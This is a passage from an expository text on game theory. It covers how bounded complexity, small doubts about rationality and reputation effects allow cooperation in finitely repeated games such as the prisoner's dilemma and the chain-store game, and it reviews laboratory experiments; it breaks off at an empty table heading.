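Players may also fall short of the best strategy because it is too complicated for them. Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that such players can cooperate even if they know each other's payoffs and choose the best strategy they can carry out.

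Neyman measures complexity with a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It enters the cooperating state whenever the opponent cooperates and the defecting state whenever the opponent defects. A trigger strategy also needs two, but it never leaves the defecting state once it enters.

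The best reply to a trigger strategy is to cooperate for N − 1 rounds and then defect, which requires a machine with at least N states. While the opponent keeps cooperating, the machine receives the same input every round, so it can count rounds only by moving to a new state each time. With fewer than N states, it must return to an earlier one before the game ends and then repeat the same cycle of moves. If it has always cooperated up to that point, it will cooperate in the last round too.

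Suppose both players in a hundred-round game must choose machines with at least two but fewer than a hundred states. Neither can wait until the last round to defect against a trigger strategy, and a player who defects earlier loses more than they gain. Two trigger strategies therefore form an exact Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, with cooperation in every round.

Neyman's theorem, as he states it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, goes much further. It covers any whole number k and any sufficiently long game of N rounds. If the number of states allowed to each player's machine lies between the k-th root of N and N to the power k, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/k of those from full cooperation. With k = 2, the machines in a game of 10,000 rounds could have up to 100 million states each, if 10,000 rounds are enough for the theorem to apply. *Finitely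 Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to cases where only one of the two machines has such a limit.

A machine with that many states could easily count to the last round if it had no other task. The players prevent this by choosing their machines at random and building complicated sequences of moves into their cooperation. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, this "exhausts" the machine, which needs all its capacity to follow the pattern. The paper also calls such equilibria fragile, because a little noise in the moves makes the pattern collapse. The simple equilibrium with two trigger strategies needs no such pattern, but it applies only to machines with fewer states than there are rounds.

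If the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the game, the limit on them no longer matters and only defection remains. Neyman notes that so many states would be far from practical. Writing down the number of possible strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

Cooperation also depends on players having a limit on complexity but no preference for simpler strategies below that limit. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied players who choose the machine with the highest average payoff and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest states. These players cannot sustain steady cooperation even in an infinitely repeated game. If both always cooperate, neither uses the state that would punish a defection, so each would remove it, and the other could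 then defect safely.

Neyman's players, like those in Radner's ex ante version, must commit to a strategy before play begins. Skyrms observes that tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect here, because the last round by itself is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A player who could choose a new machine for that round would need only one state to defect.

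## How small a departure, in how long a game

Radner obtained his cartels by choosing a tolerance ε and then making the game long enough. The reputation models likewise choose a prior δ first and then a long horizon. A defender of backward induction can instead fix the length of the game and then keep shrinking the departure from perfect rationality. In the games discussed so far, this restores the backward-induction outcome.

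In the chain-store game with 20 towns and b = 0.5, a competitor enters if the chance of a fight is below one half. If competitors put the chance δ that the store is strong at one in a billion, the first one enters, and the store fights with a probability of about 1 in 1,900. If δ is one in a trillion, that probability is about 1 in 1.9 million. As δ goes to zero, play approaches Selten's prediction.

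With δ still at one in a billion, the first competitor stays out if there are 30 towns, and the first 971 stay out if there are 1,000.

### The prior that deters the first competitor

In a game with N towns, the first competitor stays out if δ is above bᴺ. This cut-off falls exponentially as the game gets longer, but how fast it falls depends on how bold the competitors are:

| Number of towns | Prior needed if b = 0.5 | Prior needed if b = 0.9 |
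|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | about 0.59 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 0.35 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 0.12 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | about 1 in 38,000 |

Competitors with b = 0.9 enter unless a fight is at least 90% likely. In a 20-town game, a one-in-ten doubt is too small to deter the first of them. The doubt needed to deter entry can therefore vary widely between games of the same length, from an amount that looks negligible to more than one in ten.

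### The jump in the store's average profit

Kreps and Wilson also give a formula for what an ordinary store expects to earn. Let k be the smallest number of towns for which bᵏ is below δ. Unless δ exactly equals one of the cut-offs, the store expects a total of a(N − k + 1) if N is at least k, and nothing if N is smaller. With Selten's payoffs (a = 1.5 and b = 0.5), its average profit per town is as follows:

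| Prior δ | 5 towns | 20 towns | 100 towns | 1,000 towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.37 | 1.49 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0.08 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, the average falls to 0 if the prior is small enough. In every row except the last, it rises towards 1.5 as the number of towns grows. In the limit of a very long game, the store earns *a* per town if δ is positive and 0 if δ is zero, which Kreps and Wilson call a "discontinuity".

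The jump occurs because the number of extra towns the store loses when the prior is smaller doesn't depend on how many towns there are in total. With b = 0.5, the store loses one more town each time δ is halved. If δ is a thousand times smaller, the store loses about ten more, which is half of a 20-town game but only 1% of a 1,000-town game.

If δ shrinks as the game grows, the result depends on how fast δ shrinks. If δ halves with every two towns added, the store deters competitors in about half the towns, and its average profit approaches 0.75. Other rates of decline can produce any average between 0 and 1.5.

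### What makes a game long

The outcome in this model depends on how many chances the store has to show that it will fight. Kreps and Wilson consider a store that faces a single competitor repeatedly, and let the two meet more often for proportionally smaller stakes. With three rounds and a one-in-ten prior, the competitor enters at once. If we divide each round into ten, with a tenth of the stakes in each, the competitor stays out for the first 27 of the 30 rounds. With still finer divisions, it stays out until almost the last instant. But if everyone knows that the store is ordinary, the competitor always enters, however finely we divide the rounds.

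The store must also care enough about the future. Suppose each town counts β times as much as the one before. If β is below 1/(a + 1), which is 0.4 with Selten's payoffs, even keeping out every later competitor would not make up for the loss from one fight. An ordinary store then accepts the first entrant however many towns there are, and a competitor stays out only if δ itself is above b. If β is above 1/(a + 1), deterrence is possible if the game is long enough.

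### Slower guarantees in the prisoner's dilemma

The same two orders give opposite results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Row moves second, both players defect in every round if δ is below (1/3)ᴺ. For any fixed δ above zero, they cooperate in nearly every round of a long enough game.

When both players move at once, the theorem in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* guarantees much less in games of ordinary length. A rational Row is guaranteed to imitate tit-for-tat when enough rounds remain, but the number required is roughly proportional to 1/δ. With the running payoffs, it is 5,002 for a prior δ of one in a thousand and about five million for one in a million. In the chain-store game with b = 0.5, the same priors deter the first competitor once there are 10 and 20 towns, respectively.

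But the 1/δ figure is only a loose upper bound. In the version where Row moves second, which Cox and colleagues solved exactly, Column begins by cooperating if the game has at least 7 rounds with the first prior, or 13 with the second. The proof does not determine the minimum length needed when both players move at once.

In a 1,000-round game with a prior of one in a thousand, the theorem doesn't guarantee any cooperation. But if Row moves second, both players are certain to cooperate in the first 993 rounds.

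### Tolerances that shrink as the game grows

Mailath and colleagues prove that if a game has a fixed, finite number of rounds and finitely many choices in each, and players do not randomize, the only ε-equilibria are the subgame-perfect equilibria when ε is small enough. This is true whether players value a gain as of the start of the game or as of the moment they could take it.

The proof relies on the game having only finitely many combinations of strategies. In each combination that is not subgame perfect, some player could gain a positive amount by switching strategies at some point in the game. An ε smaller than all these amounts rules out every such combination.

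The ε needed for cooperation depends on the length of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs and gains averaged over all N rounds, trigger strategies allow full cooperation if ε is at least 1/N. If ε is smaller, both players must defect throughout, because the last player to cooperate could gain at least 1 in total by defecting from then on. Even as ε shrinks to zero in longer games, full cooperation remains possible if ε is 2/N, but no cooperation is possible if it is 1/(2N).

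If players value gains as of the start of the game and don't average them over the rounds, discounting makes the cut-off for ε fall faster as the game gets longer. With a discount factor of β = 0.99, ruling out cooperation requires an ε below about 0.37 in a 100-round game and about 0.00004 in a 1,000-round game.

If players can randomize, some cooperation survives at any positive ε. For instance, a player who cooperates in the last round with probability 0.01 gives up only 0.01 on average. But Mailath and colleagues also show that in a fixed game, if a sequence of these approximate equilibria converges as ε goes to zero, its limit is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so this cooperation disappears.

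*Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine 2008, a reprint of a 1983 paper) shows that subgame-perfect equilibria of infinitely long games are limits of ε-equilibria of finite games, as the finite games become longer and ε becomes smaller. The result applies when events in the distant future have little effect on payoffs as valued at the start, as when players discount the future and payoffs in each round are bounded.

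In an endless prisoner's dilemma with β = 0.99, for example, trigger strategies form an exact equilibrium. If the game ends after N rounds, a player can gain by defecting in the last one, but that gain, valued at the start, approaches zero as N grows. Cooperation in the endless game is therefore the limit of approximate equilibria in finite games, but not of their exact equilibria. If players accept slightly less than the best payoff, this supports Rosenthal's view that very long contests should resemble endless ones.

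*Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) applies the same approach to simplifications of a game other than cutting it short. It identifies exactly when a game's equilibria are limits of ε-equilibria of versions with fewer strategies.

In some other games, backward induction is much less sensitive to small changes. Suppose that two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which loses a tenth of its value each time they fail to agree. By backward induction, whoever proposes in the last round keeps the whole pie. Suppose instead that the other person would refuse anything less than half in that round. If the game has 50 rounds, this changes the first proposer's share by less than 0.3% of the pie, because the effect shrinks by a tenth with each step back.

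In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the effect of a change in the last round does not shrink in this way. If both players will cooperate in the last round as long as nobody has defected, cooperating becomes worthwhile in every earlier round too.

### Whether play jumps when common knowledge weakens

Aumann (1992), in *Irrationality in game theory*, argued that a small amount of irrationality resolves the paradox of the centipede game. Hart and Neyman (1995), in *Game and Economic Theory*, quote him as saying that players should certainly be rational at the end, but that starting in the "most pathologically pessimistic" way seems foolish. In his view, players can be rational, know a great deal about one another's rationality, and still do well by letting the game continue.

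Together with his 1995 theorem, this suggests that play changes abruptly as soon as common knowledge of rationality is slightly less than perfect.

Binmore rejects this "sharp discontinuity", which he attributes to Aumann. He also objects that theorists could use it to protect the theory from experiments, by claiming that results about perfect common knowledge have no relevance to real people. In the centipede equilibrium he favours, where the second player would sometimes have continued, continuing is rational for the first player even under perfect common knowledge.

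We can test both views on the four-turn game that Rita and Bruce play, where each of them is an altruist with probability δ. Suppose δ is below 1/49, or about 2%. The overall chance that Rita passes at turn 1 is then 7δ, which is 0.7% if one player in a thousand is an altruist and 7% if one in a hundred is. If she passes, Bruce concludes that she has a one-in-seven chance of being an altruist, however small δ was. That makes a selfish Bruce indifferent between taking and passing, and the overall chance that he passes is also one in seven. Passing therefore earns Rita 40 cents on average, the same as taking the money at once.

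As δ goes to zero, Rita's passes disappear, but Bruce would still pass about one time in seven if he got a turn. The outcome therefore matches backward induction even though Bruce's strategy doesn't. This limit is an equilibrium of the kind Binmore favours.

In this game, Rita's behaviour changes gradually as δ rises from 0, which supports Binmore. But it jumps at 1/49. Just below that value, she passes about one time in seven, and just above it, she always passes. In a twenty-turn game with pots that keep doubling, the jump occurs at about one in 282 million, so any doubt a real person might have about an opponent would almost certainly exceed it. Aumann's description of a sudden change is therefore a good approximation for long games, though not exactly true of any finite one.

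A modeller who treats players as "almost perfectly rational" therefore has to state how large the departure is compared with the length of the game. This means comparing N with 1/ε in the prisoner's dilemma without discounting, and with log(1/δ)/log(1/b) in the chain-store game, where that ratio is the number of towns above which the first competitor stays out. With b = 0.5, a modeller who predicts entry in the first of five towns must assume that competitors put the chance of a strong store below about 3%, which is often reasonable. To predict entry in the first of a hundred towns, the modeller must assume that they put it below one in 10³⁰, and it is hard to see what evidence about a store could justify such confidence.

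## Which kinds of irrationality change the outcome

In a 10,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs and a 1% chance that a player is a behavioural type, the prediction depends on what that type does. If the type plays tit-for-tat, the theorem of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson guarantees mutual cooperation in more than 8,000 of the rounds. If the type always defects or always cooperates, rational players still defect throughout, as Weinstein and Yildiz (2012) point out in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*. They gain nothing by cooperating with such an opponent, so nobody has a reason to imitate one. A theorist who wants to explain cooperation can choose a type that produces it, so the result may only reflect that choice.

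### Any outcome from a one per cent doubt

Under the *folk theorem* for infinitely repeated games, any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if players are patient enough and each gets more than their minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that a small doubt about rationality has the same effect in long, finitely repeated games with two players. For any such payoffs and any positive prior probability of irrationality, one can choose behavioural types so that some sequential equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to those payoffs.

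One simple type of irrational player follows a chosen pattern of play until somebody breaks it, then plays an equilibrium of the stage game for good. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a pattern that lets Row exploit Column could have both players cooperate in odd rounds, and Row defect while Column cooperates in even rounds. Row then averages 2.5 per round and Column 0.5. Suppose each player sees a 1% chance that the other is this type, which here means defecting forever once somebody breaks the pattern.

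If Column breaks the pattern, she gets at most 3 in that round and nothing afterwards. If she keeps to it with n rounds left, she gets about n/2 from a behavioural type and loses at most 2 if a rational Row breaks it. Keeping to it is therefore better for her while more than about 800 rounds remain. Row has even more to lose by breaking it. In a 10,000-round game, Column puts up with the pattern for at least the first 9,200 rounds.

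This simple type is enough for the prisoner's dilemma, where the stage-game equilibrium holds both players to their minmax payoff. Other games need harsher punishments. In the two-firm market described earlier, each firm earns 2/9 per round in Cournot's equilibrium, but a rival that floods the market can reduce its profit to 0. If firms choose from a finite list of outputs, the theorem therefore also covers payoffs between 0 and 2/9, such as a permanent glut in which each firm earns 0.05. To sustain the glut, each firm must expect its rival to flood the market if it cuts its own output. A rational firm would not carry out that punishment near the end of the game, so the threat would unravel.

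Fudenberg and Maskin prevent this by dividing the game into three phases:

- In the opening phase, rational firms and behavioural types alike produce the target output. They answer any deviation with a fixed number of rounds of flooding, and start the count again if someone deviates during the punishment. Eleven rounds are enough here, because no firm can earn more than 0.5 in a single round.
- In a short middle phase, punishments already under way continue, but new deviations bring no immediate response.
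- In the final phase, firms play Cournot's equilibrium, except that a behavioural type floods the market to the end if only its rival deviated in the middle phase. It does so by rule, so this threat does not unravel.

With a prior of 1%, the final phase must last roughly 2,500 rounds for such an unlikely punishment to deter anyone. The length of this phase does not depend on N, so in a long enough game nearly every round falls in the opening phase.

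The construction also requires a rational firm that sees its rival deviate in the middle phase to conclude that the rival is a behavioural type. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that the theorem can fail under other beliefs. Kreps questioned this assumption because a type that prefers to follow the plan seems less likely than a rational firm to deviate from it. Fudenberg and Maskin answered with a version in which the behavioural type occasionally moves at random during the middle phase, so that the required belief follows from Bayes' rule.

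Fudenberg and Maskin show only that an equilibrium with the chosen payoffs exists, whereas every sequential equilibrium of the tit-for-tat model leads to cooperation if the game is long enough. Still, reputation models had seemed to give much sharper predictions than infinitely repeated games, and they lose that advantage if the theorist can freely choose the irrational type.

The chain-store result is less exposed to this objection because each competitor cares only about its own town. Weinstein and Yildiz cite a 1989 theorem by Fudenberg and Levine about a patient player who meets a series of such short-lived opponents. If there is some chance that this player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, it earns nearly as much as it would by actually committing, whatever other types of player are possible. A store can therefore deter entry if competitors think it might always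 fight, even if they also think it might be some stranger type.

### A hundred messages and two opposite predictions

Changing what players believe about one another's beliefs can also change the prediction. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) illustrates this with a version of Rubinstein's e-mail game. Two players simultaneously decide whether to attack. Each gets 0.4 if both attack, a lone attacker gets −0.6, and a player who holds back gets 0. If these payoffs are common knowledge, both attacking and both holding back are equilibria.

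Now suppose there is an even chance that attacking pays 0.8 less than this, and only player 1 learns whether it does. If it doesn't, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-in-two chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

If player 2 receives nothing, she thinks bad payoffs are twice as likely as a lost message, so she holds back. If player 1 sends a message and gets no reply, he thinks his message is twice as likely to have been lost as her reply. He therefore expects her to hold back with probability at least 2/3, so he holds back too. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so neither player attacks even after a hundred messages.

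If the alternative is instead that the payoff from attacking is 0.8 higher, the same steps lead both players to attack, again regardless of how many messages they have exchanged. After a hundred messages, the players have about a hundred layers of knowledge that the payoffs are normal, but their choice still depends on a possibility they both ruled out many messages earlier.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens very generally. An action is *rationalizable* if a rational player could choose it while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. Suppose a modeller has measured the first hundred layers of the players' beliefs almost exactly. For any action that is rationalizable in the resulting model, there is another model that fits the measurements equally well and in which that action is the *only* rationalizable one. If the modeller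 has used a stricter concept, such as subgame perfection, to discard some rationalizable actions, the players may still take one of them.

The proof assumes that, for every action, there are possible payoffs that would make it best whatever the other players do. Wang (2026) explains in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* that this cannot hold in games that unfold over time, because changing a strategy's moves at points that play never reaches does not change the payoff. Chen and Penta extended the result to such games in 2012 under weaker conditions. Ben-Porath had found that players in the centipede game may continue for several turns even when there is common certainty of rationality at the start. The extension implies that slightly different beliefs about payoffs can make such play the only prediction.

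Wang also studies modellers who are confident that only certain payoffs are possible. They can safely narrow their predictions by assuming strong belief in rationality, which means that players go on believing each other rational for as long as the moves so far allow. If every kind of payoff is possible, that assumption rules out nothing further, because any surprising move would be rational under some payoffs.

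The e-mail example also departs further from the original game than a reputation model does. The normal payoffs had a probability of only one half before the messages, whereas a reputation model keeps the probability of the standard game close to 1. Weinstein and Yildiz note that if this probability must stay close to 1, nearby models can make holding back the only prediction, but they cannot do the same for attacking. Their theorem is therefore a warning to modellers who cannot fully observe players' beliefs, and it does not show that rare behavioural types can produce every rationalizable outcome.

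### Small doubts that leave the induction intact

Many small departures make no difference. In its second model of the prisoner's dilemma, *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* replaces the tit-for-tat player with one who has unusual payoffs in each round. Suppose there is a small chance that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, so that defecting alone is worth only 1 to him instead of 3. Everyone knows that Column has the usual payoffs. She will therefore defect in the last round, and even a Row who enjoys cooperation will defect too, because he prefers 0 to −1. Nothing that happens earlier can change this, so the usual induction applies and both players defect throughout.

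If each player might enjoy cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds, but constant defection is still an equilibrium too. With these payoffs, a player who enjoys cooperation will cooperate in the last round only if the other player is more than 50% likely to do the same, so two such players who expect each other to defect will both defect. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, starts by cooperating whatever he expects the other player to do, and rational players can rely on that.

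Weinstein and Yildiz later showed that doubts about single-round payoffs can have all the effects that behavioural types have, if the possible payoffs and beliefs are varied enough. They constructed a rational player whose beliefs leave tit-for-tat as the only reasonable plan. The construction relies on players who do not know their own payoffs, and they left open whether the result holds when players do know them.

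They also prove that reputation has no effect if it is common knowledge that everyone's payoffs are close to the stated ones. In the running example, they must be within less than half a unit, because defecting always yields exactly 1 more than cooperating. Both players then defect in every round, however long the game. Small differences in payoffs therefore can't overturn the induction if players are certain the differences are small, even though a tiny chance of a very different opponent can.

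Occasional slips can even strengthen the case for backward induction. Ben-Porath assumes common certainty of rationality, but also that players may fail to carry out the move they intended. If it is common certainty at the start that every outcome is possible, and that the chance of a slip at each point is very small, players choose their backward-induction strategies. They attribute any surprising move to a slip rather than to faulty reasoning, so common certainty of rationality survives throughout the game.

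How small the chance must be depends on the length of the game and the spread of the payoffs. Ben-Porath's formula gives about 0.8% for Rita and Bruce's four-turn game, but this is conservative. Suppose a player who tries to take the money passes by mistake one time in ten, independently at each turn. At turn 3, Rita can take $1.60, while passing would bring her $1.36 on average, so she still tries to take the money. Similar calculations show that the players also try to take it at turns 1 and 2.

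In the same game, a 3% chance of meeting an altruist was enough to make a selfish Rita pass at turn 1. An altruist who has passed once will pass again, so a selfish player can gain by passing to look like an altruist. A slip is only weak evidence of what a player will do next. Ben-Porath allows one slip to make another more likely, but requires the chance of a further slip to stay small whatever has happened. This condition excludes altruists, because they are likely to keep passing.

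In the chain-store game, the outcome depends heavily on what makes a store fierce. Milgrom and Roberts had suggested that the store might have committed itself in advance, for instance by giving its managers contracts that reward them for fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, consider whether a rational store would choose such a commitment. In their model, the store has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan covering every town. Competitors see an announcement of the plan that is almost always accurate, though any plan could produce any announcement by mistake. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, every competitor enters and no store ever fights.

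To see why, suppose the committed store's plan did include fighting, and consider the last town where it would fight. An ordinary store would accept entry there, since it could not deter anyone later. A committed store would plan to fight there only if the threat were certain to keep that town's competitor out. An ordinary store would then imitate the plan in all earlier towns to benefit from the same threat. The competitor would therefore have learned nothing about which kind of store it faces, and would enter because the prior chance of a committed store is too low to deter it. This contradicts the requirement that the threat keep it out.

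Announcing a plan does not help the store, because competitors who have worked out the equilibrium plan dismiss any other announcement as an error. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude commitments to randomize, which they acknowledge might restore some deterrence. Their result weakens the case for treating the fierce type as a rational store that has committed itself to fighting, but it does not affect a store that fights by temperament or habit.

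### Forgetful opponents and uncertain endings

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, objected that tit-for-tat is both the input and the output of the four economists' theorem. They wanted cooperation to emerge from a broad mixture of types not chosen to produce it. They found such a result for games of *common interest*, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. In their simplest example, each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Both players choosing B every time is an equilibrium, even when the game is repeated.

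Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton that reacts only to the last few moves. The possible automata must include all those that repeat one action. Aumann and Sorin prove that when the chance is small enough and the game long enough, equilibria without randomization exist, and all of them give both players close to the best payoffs. If both players kept playing B, one of them could switch to playing A every time. The other would take the first player for an automaton, try different moves to see the response, and discover that A is the best reply.

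Such experiments are safe only if they soon stop affecting how the automaton plays. In another of their examples, the players can be stuck at a payoff of 2 each when 3 is available, because one possible automaton would punish the other player forever for making the move that leads to 3. If that automaton is likely enough among the possible types, neither player risks the move.

Aumann and Sorin's theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's favourite outcome is to defect alone. They avoid choosing a convenient type of irrational player, but only for games where no player is tempted to defect when the others cooperate.

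Uncertainty about the horizon also makes cooperation possible, without any behavioural types. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, assumes that players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin. With probability close to 1, they know it exactly, know that the others know it, and so on for many layers. The number of layers is a small fraction of the number of rounds. In a 10,000-round game, players might have a hundred layers, while the induction back to the first round needs thousands. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin is a single round.

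In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. They can sustain cooperation even if their deadlines are so closely related that the game's ending is almost common knowledge.

Neyman's result, like Fudenberg and Maskin's, shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't explain why players would choose it. The same tiny uncertainty about the horizon also allows an equilibrium close to any other feasible payoffs above the minmax level.

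### Choosing among the types

To answer their own objection, Fudenberg and Maskin suggested judging an equilibrium by the kind of irrationality it needs. The type that lets Row exploit Column follows an arbitrary pattern, and both players would have to think of the same one. Tit-for-tat is much simpler, and the four economists call it "quite natural". They note that it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament for computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Aumann and Sorin recall a 1978 result that also favours it. Aumann and Kurz, with help from Cave, had studied an endless prisoner's dilemma in which players remember only the opponent's last move, and found that repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies left only tit-for-tat.

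Axelrod's tournament is weaker support than it seems. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulations to the limited set of strategies, which removed constant defection as an equilibrium and introduced cooperative equilibria. An appeal to naturalness succeeds only if theorists fix the standard for naturalness before they know which outcome it favours, and if the types that meet it push play in the same direction. Weinstein and Yildiz say that adding a type who always defects would not undo the cooperation that tit-for-tat produces. But if a second type rewarded a different pattern of play, rational players would have to decide which to imitate, and the theorem about tit-for-tat does not cover that case.

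Researchers can also measure types, among people or language models, instead of choosing them by intuition. They must estimate the types from data other than the behaviour they want to explain, or they are still choosing a type to fit the outcome. Players' beliefs matter too, because a rational player imitates tit-for-tat only if others think tit-for-tat players exist. Researchers can learn little about those beliefs from outcomes alone. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a model with behavioural types and one with doubts about payoffs can predict almost the same distribution of outcomes, so an experimenter could hardly rule out one without ruling out the other.

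A third possibility is that evolution or learning keeps certain types in the population. *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman, 1996) puts rational players into an evolutionary model of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that uncertainty about types arises within the model. Guttman predicts more voluntary cooperation in societies where people move around less. *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity* (Guttman, 2003) presents a model with randomly matched players. In that model's only evolutionary equilibrium, reciprocators always cooperate, and opportunists cooperate until the last stage of their careers.

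An evolutionary explanation of reciprocity has to account for the advantage of defecting at the end. In a ten-round game with the running payoffs, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. An opportunist who defects only in the last round earns 21 against a tit-for-tat player, who gets 17, and two opportunists earn 18 each. Against either type of opponent, an opportunist earns 1 more than a tit-for-tat player would. If only success in the game determines who multiplies, opportunists spread, and players who defect one round earlier can then exploit them in turn. In Nachbar's simulations, cooperation eventually dies out, although some of it can flourish for long periods first. The explanation therefore works only if reciprocators get some benefit that makes up for the loss in the last round, or if they decline slowly enough to still be common when people play.

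## What people do in these games

Cooperation dies out in Nachbar's simulations. Whether it does so among people depends on how many of them cooperate without a strategic reason, and on what the others learn from meeting them. Experimenters usually study this by having people play a short repeated game many times, each time with a new partner. If players learn backward induction, defection should spread from the last round to earlier ones until no cooperation is left. If the reputation models are right, players should cooperate early and defect late as long as they think some opponents may be behavioural types. In Radner's approach, players can cooperate whenever they would gain little by defecting.

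### A computer that might play tit-for-tat

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), tested the reputation model by changing the prior directly. Everyone in their experiment made 200 choices in a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 12 and a lone cooperator got 0. There were four groups:

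| Group | What its members played |
|---|---|
| Strangers | 200 single rounds, each with a new partner |
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds, each with a new partner |
| Computer50 | The same as Partners, with a 50% chance that the opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat |
| Computer0 | The same, with a 0.1% chance |

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed the data on the 14 Partners in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Cooperation in round 1 rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the twentieth, while cooperation in round 10 fell from 14% to 0%. Their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares all four groups. The Computer50 group cooperated most and the Strangers least, while the Partners and the Computer0 group did not differ significantly.

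These results broadly fit the reputation model, but they don't show that players were imitating tit-for-tat. A 50% chance of meeting a tit-for-tat computer would encourage almost anyone to cooperate, including a player who never thinks about what an opponent believes.

The Strangers could not build a reputation, yet some were still cooperating after 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the population contains a significant number of altruistic types. In the published abstract of *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they call this "homemade altruism", because people bring it to the laboratory. They add that players' beliefs about how common altruists are may be accurate. Single rounds therefore provide an independent measure of behavioural types.

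In an earlier experiment, which Cox and colleagues describe, Camerer and Weigelt created the behavioural types themselves by giving a few second movers in a repeated investment game payoffs that made it better to honour the first mover's trust. As the end approached, first movers trusted less and second movers betrayed them more, as sequential equilibrium predicts. The numbers fitted the theory if first movers believed that another 17% of second movers would honour trust without the special payoffs. Camerer and Weigelt then removed those payoffs, and a prior of 17% predicted the new results surprisingly well.

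This is some of the best evidence for the reputation model. But when Neral and Ochs changed the payoffs in a similar game, players responded in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts.

### Showing players an opponent's record

Cox and colleagues tried to remove the doubt that a reputation depends on. They had 264 people at Ohio State University play ten-round games in which one player moved first in each round. After five games, the players learned they would play five more, against new opponents. In one version, both players could now see each other's choices from the first five games, while in the control version only the second mover could see the first mover's.

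If a second mover's record shows that they cooperated for eight rounds and then defected against a cooperating partner, they are not a tit-for-tat player, and both players should defect from the start. In the first five games, some second movers' main pattern was to defect at once, or to cooperate and then defect for good. Yet only 26% of these players mainly defected at once after their records became visible.

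First movers also became more trusting. Of those who had usually defected in round 1, 73% usually cooperated in round 1 once they could see records, compared with 32% in the control version. Overall cooperation was only slightly higher than in the control version, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but there was no sign of the decrease that the reputation model predicts.

Cox and colleagues explain the results with a simpler kind of player. This player guesses how long the opponent will keep playing tit-for-tat and works out when to defect, without asking whether a rational opponent would play that way. Suppose such a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to begin defecting in any of the ten rounds or to play tit-for-tat to the end. A first mover should then cooperate for nine rounds and a second mover for eight. These players find a record of eight rounds of cooperation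 encouraging, even if it ends in defection.

Kagel and McGee had teams of two play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and recorded their discussions. According to Embrey and colleagues, the teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing.

A defender of reputation models could reply that the records rule out only tit-for-tat. Some people might cooperate for eight rounds out of habit, and others might imitate them. But the defender would then be choosing a type to fit results already seen.

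### When cooperation starts, and how it unravels

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect sooner. Selten and Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games and found that the average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection moved later, from before round 2 to after round 5.

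To explain the conflict, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants. They then ran their own at New York University, where students played 20 or 30 games and earned between $12 and $35. The games had an "easy" and a "difficult" version. In both versions, players got 51 points each if they both cooperated and 39 each if they both defected. A lone defector got 63 points in the easy version and 87 in the difficult one, while a lone cooperator got 22 and 5. Each version had a four-round and an eight-round form.

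To predict who would cooperate in round 1, Embrey and colleagues imagined a player choosing between a trigger strategy and constant defection, against an opponent making the same choice. They calculated how likely the opponent must be to use the trigger strategy for cooperation to be worth trying. A longer game lowers this figure, as in Rasmusen's example. The arrows in the table run from the first 15 games to the later ones:

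| Version | Chance of a trigger strategy needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
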